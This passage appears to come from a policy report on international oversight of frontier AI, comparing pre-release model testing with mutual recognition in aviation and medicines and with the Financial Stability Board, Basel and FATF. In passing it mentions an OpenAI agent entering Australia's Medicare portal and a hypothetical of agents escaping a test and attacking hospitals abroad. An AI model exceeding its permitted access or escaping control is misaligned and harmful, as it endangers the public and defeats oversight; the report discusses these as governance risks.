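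On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had "blocked" foreign testers, but the published evidence shows only a request.

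Even a short interruption in access can defeat the purpose of testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched their new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If the institute received the models only when access returned, the public had already been using them for almost three weeks. The institute could presumably have tested the public versions in the meantime, but their filters would have made it harder to see what the underlying models could do.

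### Proposals for legal powers

On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a law to replace this reliance on goodwill. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a defined threshold for unacceptable risk, a legal power to obtain models and a power to stop their deployment.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or ban a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The campaign group ControlAI had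 earlier proposed making the institute the regulator.

The committee's version seems better. Developers may show their unfinished models more freely to researchers who cannot punish them, and a scientist can report an awkward result without also having to defend a ban. Companies would still be somewhat cautious, since the institute would give its evidence to the regulator. But separating the two bodies would make clear who is responsible for the measurement and who for the decision.

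A committee can only recommend legislation. In July, Narayan told Parliament that a law could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October, he promised to amend an existing cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. As he described them, the amendments would not give the institute a right to test models.

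Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access to models. It would help British testing companies meet common standards, with a national body certifying them, and do more research on how to verify claims about AI systems. This work would be useful whatever the US government decides, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK. This would probably work on a company that wanted British customers and was merely reluctant to share, but it would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, which had no foreign customers. Parliament could also require unfiltered access to the model underlying any product sold in Britain. That could cover Mythos 5.1 indirectly, because Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model.

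The US government could still forbid Anthropic from sharing it, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic would then have to break American law, break British law or withdraw Fable 5.1 from the UK, and it would almost certainly withdraw.

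## Mutual recognition in aviation and medicines

In other industries, governments already rely on one another's safety checks without a world regulator. An aircraft registered in Ireland can fly to Brazil on its Irish certificate, and an American pharmacy can sell tablets from an Irish factory that only Irish officials have recently inspected. These arrangements took years to build, and the one in aviation failed disastrously with the Boeing 737 MAX.

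### Minimum standards and audits in aviation

In 1944, 52 governments negotiated a treaty in Chicago that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Article 33 of the treaty, reprinted in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), requires each member to accept another member's certificate that an aircraft is fit to fly. The duty applies only if the rules behind the certificate are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the treaty.

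A member that departs from one of these standards must tell ICAO immediately, and ICAO tells the other members. If an aircraft fell short of an airworthiness standard when officials certified it, the certificate must list every shortfall, so foreign officials know what they are accepting. The aircraft also needs permission from each country it enters. A comparable certificate for an AI model might have to state that nobody had tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

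Article 33 covers the certificate of an individual aircraft, which comes from the country where the owner registers it. It does not cover the approval of a new design, known as a type certificate. European officials also have to approve the design of a new Boeing model before a European airline can register it at home.

ICAO audits national authorities because signing the treaty doesn't prove that a country's inspectors are competent. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that an audit can identify a "Significant Safety Concern" about a country's ability to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic control. ICAO then helps to fix the problem. For example, after an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there.

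ICAO cannot keep an unsafe airline out of a country's airspace, but individual governments can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. It downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until it restored the rating in September 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, however safe, because the FAA was judging the Mexican authority.

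Good audit results do not guarantee recognition either. In *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a paper for ICAO's assembly, South Africa complained that governments still made foreign companies obtain a near-identical local approval. It also said that existing agreements usually favoured developed countries. The paper gives no figures, and South Africa had an interest in the outcome, but its complaint suggests that governments were still applying Article 33 selectively 78 years after they wrote it.

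### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States and the European Union extended recognition to aircraft designs in a safety agreement that took effect in 2011. When an American company designs an aircraft, the FAA certifies it and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates the FAA's decision. The roles reverse for a European design. The validating authority accepts most of the other's findings, concentrates on matters such as new technology and differences between the two sets of rules, and then issues its own certificate. Both sides keep the power to act immediately against a safety risk.

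The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modification of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967. EASA validated the decision later that month. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the largest tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. EASA had the legal power to examine anything, but it chose what to examine from an incomplete description. Boeing had not presented MCAS as a critical new system, so EASA had little reason to single it out for close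 review.

A MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. Aviation authorities then reacted in an unusual order:

| March 2019 | Authorities that stopped flights | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia | Tells foreign authorities that the MAX is airworthy |
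| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, EASA | Says it has no basis for grounding the aircraft |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Grounds the aircraft |

The authority that knew the aircraft best was among the last to act. The others had no better technical evidence at first but were willing to act on less. Their decision was right, although some also had commercial or political reasons to be tough on Boeing, since Europe is home to its main rival, Airbus, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States.

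EASA also refused to rely on the FAA for the aircraft's return to service. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and review the design more broadly. It also wanted both accidents to be sufficiently understood and pilots to be properly trained. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed 70 days later, on 27 January 2021.

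The American and European conditions were mostly the same, but EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on making the aircraft less vulnerable to sensor failures. These differences are fairly modest for a review that took almost two years, but EASA could not have known that in advance.

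The major independent authorities corrected the American decision by grounding the MAX, but only after the second crash, 132 days after the first. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but the FAA did not publish the estimate. A foreign regulator that had seen it might well have acted sooner, so sharing the evidence behind a certificate can matter as much as the certificate itself.

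Countries should not each have to certify every aircraft from scratch. Most do not have the engineers, and a second review may miss the same problems as the first. It helped in March 2019 that several authorities had enough expertise and legal power to stop relying on the FAA within two days.

### Factory inspections for medicines

The EU and the United States recognise much less of each other's work in medicines than in aviation. They accept each other's factory inspections, which check matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and whether each batch contains the right dose. But each decides for itself whether to allow a medicine on its market.

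Aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, illustrates the difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2021, but the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusal that December. The regulators disagreed about how much evidence of benefit was enough, which a factory inspection could not have settled.

Even this limited recognition took a long time. An agreement signed in 1998 gave the two sides three years to assess each other's inspectorates. They did not finish, and the agreement went largely unused for medicines. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors, and the two sides began again in 2014.

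The FDA had to assess each EU country separately, because national authorities carry out the inspections. Its staff reviewed each country's laws, procedures and inspection reports, and observed European inspectorates' audits of one another. European officials had only one American inspectorate to assess and finished in 2017. That November, the FDA began relying on inspections by eight of the 28 national authorities. It recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement and about five years after the restart.

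Starting with eight countries was sensible, because the FDA could stop repeating inspections there while it assessed the rest. The two sides also left human blood and tissues out of the agreement and put off a decision on vaccines.

The agreement includes several safeguards. Either side can inspect a factory itself or, if it gives reasons, reject a particular inspection report. It can also suspend its recognition of one national inspectorate without ending the whole agreement. The two sides alert each other to serious quality problems, so each can act on bad batches the other finds.

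### The conditions for recognition

Both arrangements depend on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks:

| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common standard | ICAO's minimum standards; broadly similar design rules | Broadly similar manufacturing rules | Guidance on some test methods, but no agreed level of danger |
| Evidence that the other regulator is competent | ICAO audits and bilateral assessments | An assessment of each inspectorate | No formal assessment of one testing institute by another |
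| A clearly defined subject | A particular design and its approved changes | A particular factory and its processes | A model whose tools, filters and settings can change weekly |
| Legal power to inspect | National authorities have it | National authorities have it | The European Commission has it; the British and American institutes do not |
| Shared evidence | Technical files and accident reports | Inspection reports and quality alerts | Voluntary sharing, with some tests classified |
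| A quick way to withdraw trust | Grounding an aircraft | A new inspection, or suspending recognition | No recognition to withdraw yet |

Regulators need a common standard before they can rely on each other's inspections. If two regulators require different things from a factory, one cannot use the other's inspection, even if it was excellent. AI test results are difficult to reproduce, which makes relying on another regulator's work even harder.

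Under Article 26 of the Chicago treaty, the country where a foreign aircraft crashes opens the investigation, and the country that registered it can send observers. Ethiopia led the investigation of the 2019 crash and sent the flight recorders to France, not the United States. Australia had no such right to investigate when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare portal, and it depended on OpenAI for its records of what the agent had done.

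### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying aviation's method to civilian AI. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify that a country had adopted and could enforce them. It would supervise national regulators, which would in turn supervise the companies. At a government's request, it could also inspect companies directly, which would help a country that could not afford its own testing institute.

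As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified country could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that use large amounts of computation for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer. They expected regulators to adjust the FLOP figure as algorithms improved. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'.

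Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other materials for building AI. In the strictest version, a country would have to write both restrictions into law to obtain a certificate.

Suppose Brazil, India and Japan all hold certificates, and Brazil keeps importing products that rely on uncertified AI. Brazil would lose its certificate, and Indian and Japanese law would then automatically restrict Brazil's AI exports. This penalty would apply unless governments agreed to waive it, whereas they normally have to agree before punishing a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would need more political will to start, and that it could unravel if a few important markets left.

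The proposal would protect trade secrets, because American officials would examine American developers and foreign inspectors would not need to see how the models work. It also falls in the middle of the options in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which range from countries reporting on themselves to international inspections of large data centres.

Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that such regimes work. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasting must explain much of that improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures mainly measure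 what governments did, and Trager and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

The 737 MAX shows that certifying a country's regulator doesn't ensure that it judges every product correctly. The FAA would almost certainly have passed an audit in 2017, because it had good laws, experienced staff and a long safety record, but it poorly understood one system in one aircraft. An American AI regulator could likewise deserve its certificate and still misjudge a particular model. Trager and colleagues allow countries to run their own assessments alongside the organisation's, as the FAA does in aviation, but these are also assessments of regulators, not products. Certified countries would also need the power to stop an individual model.

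Covering only civilian AI would also leave a gap. Schwab and colleagues note that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the twenty jurisdictions they cover, often with unpublished rules. An assessor could confirm that a country had a good civilian regulator without learning whether a security agency could overrule it.

### Pooling the markets of middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose an agreement that does not need the United States or China to join. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary for Project Syndicate, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would agree on common safety requirements. A developer would have to submit its models to testing before release and to independent audits, or lose access to all of these countries' markets.

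Together, these countries have roughly 2.3 billion people, so their threat is much more serious than one from Kenya or even Japan alone. Population overstates their influence, however, because developers care about revenue and many of those people do not pay for AI. The governments would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a joint position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

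The pooled-market plan puts the condition on companies, which matters if Washington refuses to take part. Under the certification plan, a careful American developer could not qualify if the United States had no certificate, just as a safe Mexican airline could not add American routes in 2022. Under the pooled-market plan, the same developer could submit to the tests and sell its model. However, its own government could still forbid the tests, as Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests.

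Pooling would probably require mutual recognition inside the group. If India, Japan and the EU each required its own test, a developer would face several queues and might launch in the largest market first. If one member's test counted throughout the group, the developer would get a benefit in return for accepting the rules. The members would then have to agree on who was competent to test, and a similar agreement took the FDA years.

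Some are sceptical that countries would carry out the threat. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts "a security deficit it cannot afford". Foreign defenders faced this problem in June, when the American export order cut off Fable 5. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* also argues that safety advocates should focus more on middle powers' national interests and less on global governance.

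This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short delay. A government could give defenders early access to a model and refuse general sale until testers had finished examining it. But each member would be tempted to allow general sale early, particularly during a wave of cyberattacks. The automatic penalties in the certification plan would reduce that temptation, but would also make countries more reluctant to join.

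Brookings, a Washington think tank, also supports collective action by middle powers but thinks it should be modest. It recommends that these countries preserve their choice of suppliers and their bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Refusing to admit an untested model might fit that advice, but banning every product made with American AI would not.

### Skill, speed and trade law

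Few countries have regulators who can judge a frontier model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Recognition between unequal regulators can easily make the weaker one dependent on the stronger, as South Africa complained in aviation.

A recognition system can work without an expert regulator in every country. Only a handful of countries design large passenger aircraft, and the rest mostly need enough skill to judge whether to trust those countries' regulators. AI could work similarly, since few countries host frontier developers. The FDA's staged approach would also let two or three capable institutes begin without waiting for the others. But most countries would then depend on tests run in the developers' home countries by officials who may want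 their own industry to succeed.

Fast updates are a harder problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts. A certificate could therefore become misleading without anyone retraining the model. The 70 days between American and European clearance of the MAX would also be a long wait in an industry where a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview appeared within about a month.

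Aviation rules sort updates by their effect on safety. A new seat cover needs little attention, while a new flight-control system needs a proper review. An AI certificate could likewise state the tested version, tools and computing limit, and lapse if the developer went outside these terms. Small changes to wording or appearance would not need another test. This would help considerably, but the developer would usually classify its own changes. The Boeing 737 MAX was an update to an approved design, and Boeing understated the most dangerous part of that update.

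Trager and colleagues think their restrictions are compatible in principle with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Those rules allow measures that protect essential security, and also measures that protect life or health if they are not used for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". Trager and colleagues note that a restriction is easier to defend if it uses an agreed international standard.

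A dispute about shrimp gives a fairly good idea of how this might go. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly by demanding essentially the same protection programme as its own and negotiating seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes and made more effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

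The case suggests that a system for certifying countries can survive a legal challenge if every country has a fair chance to qualify. Banning goods made with uncertified AI would still be much harder to administer than banning shrimp. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a chatbot to design a car's brakes, and the manufacturer may not know what its suppliers used. Restricting sales of the model itself would be easier to justify and to check.

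### If the United States stays out

An import ban would hurt member countries badly if the United States had not joined, because American companies supply most of the leading models. The American government could also retaliate with tariffs or restrict access to future models. Members would then be unlikely to maintain the ban for long, and without it the certification body would have little means of enforcing its standards.

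Export limits would be even less useful against Washington. The United States designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures many of them and relies on American military support, would be very unlikely to refuse to supply American companies. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, membership in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals, depends on geopolitical alignment. China announced its own international AI body in July 2026. For countries outside both groups, access to chips may depend more on their alliances than on how well they regulate AI.

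GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major players could still start by agreeing on minimum standards, and that wider participation could follow. Trager and colleagues also see a smaller club as an option if a global agreement fails. Members would trust one another more and could share secrets more easily, though other countries might see the standards as less legitimate.

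A club without the United States could still be useful. Its members could agree on one test, accept one another's results and require the test before a model went on sale. An American developer might well comply if the process took a few weeks and opened several large markets. The club could not stop a dangerous experiment in California, and it would struggle if the American government ordered the developer not to cooperate. But it would not need an import ban on everything made with American AI, which is the least realistic part of the certification plan.

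### Recognition of AI evaluations today

No binding agreement appears to require one government to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. The international testing network creates no such duty, and the equivalence clauses in American state laws cover only federal standards.

Article 39 is the closest the EU's AI Act comes to mutual recognition. It lets testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU certify certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems, for the European market. But it does not make foreign evaluations of general-purpose models binding on the Commission. The Commission can consider a British report as it can any other evidence.

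The medicines agreement is the more realistic template for a first step. The Commission could accept a British test of a model's hacking ability in place of its own, while keeping the decision on whether the model may be sold in Europe. It would need the full logs and a right to repeat the test. The two sides could begin with cyber tests, where the UK institute has a public record, and leave biology tests until they had agreed on how to measure biological capabilities.

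Even that would be difficult now, because an assessor using the FDA's approach would find that the UK institute lacks legal powers and the Commission has no public record of evaluations.

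## The Financial Stability Board as a model for AI

Coordination bodies are a looser arrangement than mutual recognition. They set common standards but cannot compel their members to follow them. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for such a body for AI, a global "technology stability board". His model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body in Basel that monitors the financial system and recommends rules for it. Carney became the FSB's chairman in November 2011, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

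### What Canada has proposed

Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA* reported on 14 September that Carney had made the suggestion in a Bloomberg interview. Eight days later his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By 18 November, Carney was describing a more modest minimum for international cooperation, saying in NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* that countries should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons on responding to incidents.

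The FSB does not examine individual banks, so Solomon's board, which would test every frontier model before release, would be a very different body. It would need its own specialists, secure computers and a legal right to obtain the models. Carney's minimum is much closer to what the FSB does.

Many governments want more international oversight of AI, but none besides Canada appears to have publicly endorsed this board. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation and early warning without mentioning the board, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Carney also signed a call by Finland and Norway for countries to explore a new institution under the United Nations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders behind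 that call, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, joined by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. A technology stability board could reasonably take over this work, although the network of testing institutes already does some of it.

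On 3 December, Solomon said that setting up a board had become more urgent. Global News (2026) reported that he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether governments had agreed to create it.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the FSB in April 2009 after the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, as well as organisations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States and China both belong.

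The FSB's charter says it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members decide by consensus, and the board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. However, members promise to implement international standards and to let other members review their progress.

In a typical peer review, officials from several other members study a country's rules, question its regulators and draft a report. The full membership discusses the draft, and the FSB publishes the final version with recommendations. A government that ignores them may face awkward questions at later meetings but no legal penalty. In 2011, the FSB went further and published a list of jurisdictions that would not cooperate with foreign regulators. It named only Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was an important financial centre.

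The FSB has started to write guidance on AI, though only for financial firms. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published 12 draft practices for adopting AI. It said bank boards and senior managers were "strongly encouraged to reference" them. The guidance is still far from binding, but some financial standards later became law in dozens of countries.

### How a Basel number becomes law

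The best example comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that works alongside the FSB. Its decisions have no legal force either. In 2010, it agreed on Basel III, a set of new rules for how much capital a bank must have. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The central rule is a ratio:

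capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 4.5%

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with risky ones counting for more. If a bank has €200 billion of loans with an average weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €100 billion, and it needs at least 4.5% of that, or €4.5 billion, in the best-quality capital. A buffer of 2.5% brings the total to €7 billion. A bank that dips into the buffer must limit its dividends and bonuses, while one that falls below 4.5% has broken the minimum requirement.

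The EU wrote the 4.5% figure into a regulation in 2013, and American regulators put the same figure into federal rules that year. A German or American bank that falls below that minimum breaks the law at home, and its own supervisor can act without asking the committee. An AI board could likewise agree on a level of cyber capability and a test for it, and each member would then write both into its own law. The American state laws let developers set that level, so legislators could replace the developers' levels with the agreed one.

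The committee and the FSB also produce something quite similar to a list of frontier models. They score large banks on their size, their links to other banks, their complexity, their international activity and how hard they would be to replace. A bank that accounts for 2% of the worldwide total on every measure gets 200 points. That is above the threshold of 130, so the bank goes on the FSB's yearly list of globally important banks, and its national regulator should require it to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

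Even with an agreed formula, banks can measure the same risk very differently, because large banks may use their own models to calculate risk weights. In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios about two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

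In 2017, the committee limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model. Under the rule, the bank must use a figure that is at least 72.5% of the one from a standard formula. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion and the formula puts them at €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital rises from €2.7 billion to about €3.3 billion. An AI board could copy this by letting developers run their own evaluations but also requiring a common test, and limiting how far a developer's result could fall below the common test's result.

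### Grades without penalties

The Basel Committee sends teams of foreign experts to compare each member's rules with the agreed text. They grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014, they graded the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant, partly because EU law exempted banks from holding capital against some possible losses on derivatives with pension funds, governments and ordinary companies.

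The EU has kept that exemption without penalty. Investors and other governments could use the grades to see exactly where the EU had departed from the standard, but the grades did not make the EU change the law. The grades are also based on the written rules, so a country can get a good grade even if its supervisors enforce them badly.

Delay has been a bigger problem. Members agreed on the last part of Basel III, including the 72.5% limit, in December 2017. It was due to take effect in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic.

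| Member | What happened |
|---|---|
| Canada | Began in 2023, then in 2025 indefinitely postponed further increases in the limit on banks' own models |
| Japan | Began in March 2024 for its large international banks |
| European Union | Began in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks |
| United Kingdom | Moved its starting date to January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed its version in July 2023 and had no final rule at the end of 2025 |

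Each government worried that its banks would lose business to countries that waited. The EU and Britain both pointed to uncertainty in the United States when they delayed their rules. AI regulators would face the same pressure, and eight years is a very long time in AI.

### What it costs a country to be on a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, also works without a treaty but puts much more pressure on governments than the FSB does. Its members and regional partner bodies evaluate countries' laws and how well officials apply them. A country with serious failings gets time to improve. If it does too little, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in late 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

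FATF asks its members to take special measures against countries on the black list. It makes no such general request for the grey list, but banks often check payments to those countries more carefully or stop making them, because a bank that handles criminal money can face enormous fines at home. The threat to the listed government therefore comes largely from private firms.

Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to get off it. These included prosecuting people who financed terrorism and seizing their assets. FATF sent a team to check the work before removing Pakistan from the list.

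*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing. It covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for. On average, grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP.

That is a huge effect, and it calls for caution. FATF doesn't choose countries at random, so investors may have been leaving because of corruption or political trouble that the method did not fully account for. Capital flows also swing widely in small economies with large offshore financial industries. The average therefore cannot predict the loss for any one country.

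Other studies have found smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) examined payments through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change. The two results are not directly comparable, because fewer payments do not necessarily mean less investment. Together they make it likely that a listing does some economic damage, but the amount is uncertain.

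FATF has also applied pressure unevenly. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but it has never put the country on its grey list. The United States did well in other areas, so favouritism alone does not explain this. Still, a similar AI list would matter most if it could include the countries where developers build frontier models, and those countries are best able to resist it.

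### What plays the part of supervisors and dollars

International financial standards have an effect because national authorities can enforce them. In every major member of the Basel Committee, supervisors can enter a bank, read its internal records and order changes. The European Commission has similar powers over frontier models, but the British and American testing institutes do not. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that he wanted governments to prioritise safe release "on a global basis".

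*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former chief of staff at the OECD, makes a related objection. It argues that the Basel Committee works because its members send officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and according to the essay, none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. At an AI board meeting, a European Commission official who could restrict a model might sit beside a scientist who could only test it and a diplomat who could do neither.

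This problem seems solvable, because governments can pass laws and appoint supervisors. Banking had an advantage, since many countries had supervisors before an international committee existed. For AI, national supervisors and an international committee would have to develop at the same time.

Banks also depend on dollar clearing, the process that moves dollar payments between accounts at American banks. In February 2018, the US Treasury proposed cutting the Latvian bank ABLV off from the American financial system over money laundering. Customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks, before the proposal became final, European authorities declared that the bank was failing.

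Chips and cloud computing are the closest equivalents in AI. Developers need them to train and run their models, and the United States has a great deal of control over both. But a bank needs to clear payments every day, while a developer can keep using the chips it already has after its supplier refuses to sell it more. A ban on cloud services would hurt developers sooner, though it would do little to Google or Microsoft, which own their data centres. Neither ban would work against an American company without the US government's consent.

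Access to customers is the other source of pressure, and the EU and a group of smaller countries could have some influence over it. But they would lack the many wary private banks that react to FATF's lists. A hospital that buys an AI model generally has no legal duty to check how well the home country supervises the developer, so it has little reason to react to a similar list. Governments could create that duty, perhaps beginning with their own purchases.

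### Why governments might choose a board anyway

Governments can set up a board of this kind quickly. The Basel Committee agreed on its new capital minimum in September 2010, less than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. FATF issued its first 40 recommendations within a year of its creation. In both cases, officials could start work without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to make AI central to it, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), so its presidency would be a suitable occasion to launch a board.

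In The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), Bailey calls for rigorous testing before and after release. He thinks regulation is not the right place to start, but says a more formal system may follow. A board without legal powers would suit this sequence. It could first agree on tests and compare results, then propose limits once governments trusted the measurements. The risk is that governments stay at the first stage because it requires so little of them.

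Reluctant governments can also take part in a voluntary body. President Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*), but his administration still takes part in the FSB. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chairs the FSB committee on supervisory cooperation, according to CFOtech UK. In July, she described the FSB's AI guidance for financial firms as something the United States would deliver to the G20 (Bowman, 2026, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*).

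This is limited evidence, because the guidance concerns how banks use AI and places no obligations on frontier developers. But it shows that American officials will help write international AI standards when they keep control of what becomes law at home. A treaty would require them to give up some of that control in advance.

Smaller countries could benefit even if the United States did not take part at first. Kenya, for example, could adopt an agreed capability level and test without designing either itself.

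### An emergency, and an absent United States

The collapse of Credit Suisse shows how little a coordination body can do in a crisis. The FSB had listed it among the world's most important banks, and at the end of 2022 its capital ratio was about 14%, far above the Basel minimum. Customers kept withdrawing money, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities, who had the legal powers and could offer public money, arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend. The FSB published its peer review of Switzerland in February 2024.

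An AI emergency could move faster than a bank run. If agents escaped from a test in California and began attacking hospitals abroad, the board could help governments contact one another and share technical warnings, but it could not order the company to shut the agents down. Members could prepare by naming officials who can be reached at night, establishing emergency powers if they lack them, and agreeing in advance to use them.

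American participation is the harder problem. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says many analysts doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without support from Washington and Beijing. It adds that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host its leading developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September that rapid progress did not justify constraining AI with new global governance structures.

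More than 130 governments backed a 15% global minimum tax on large companies in 2021. Many countries still collect it, so the essay in IPS Journal goes too far in saying that the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew American support. But in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American-based groups from the tax's main rules. A similar compromise on frontier AI would leave out most of the companies that the board was supposed to cover.

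## Proposals for an international agency with binding powers

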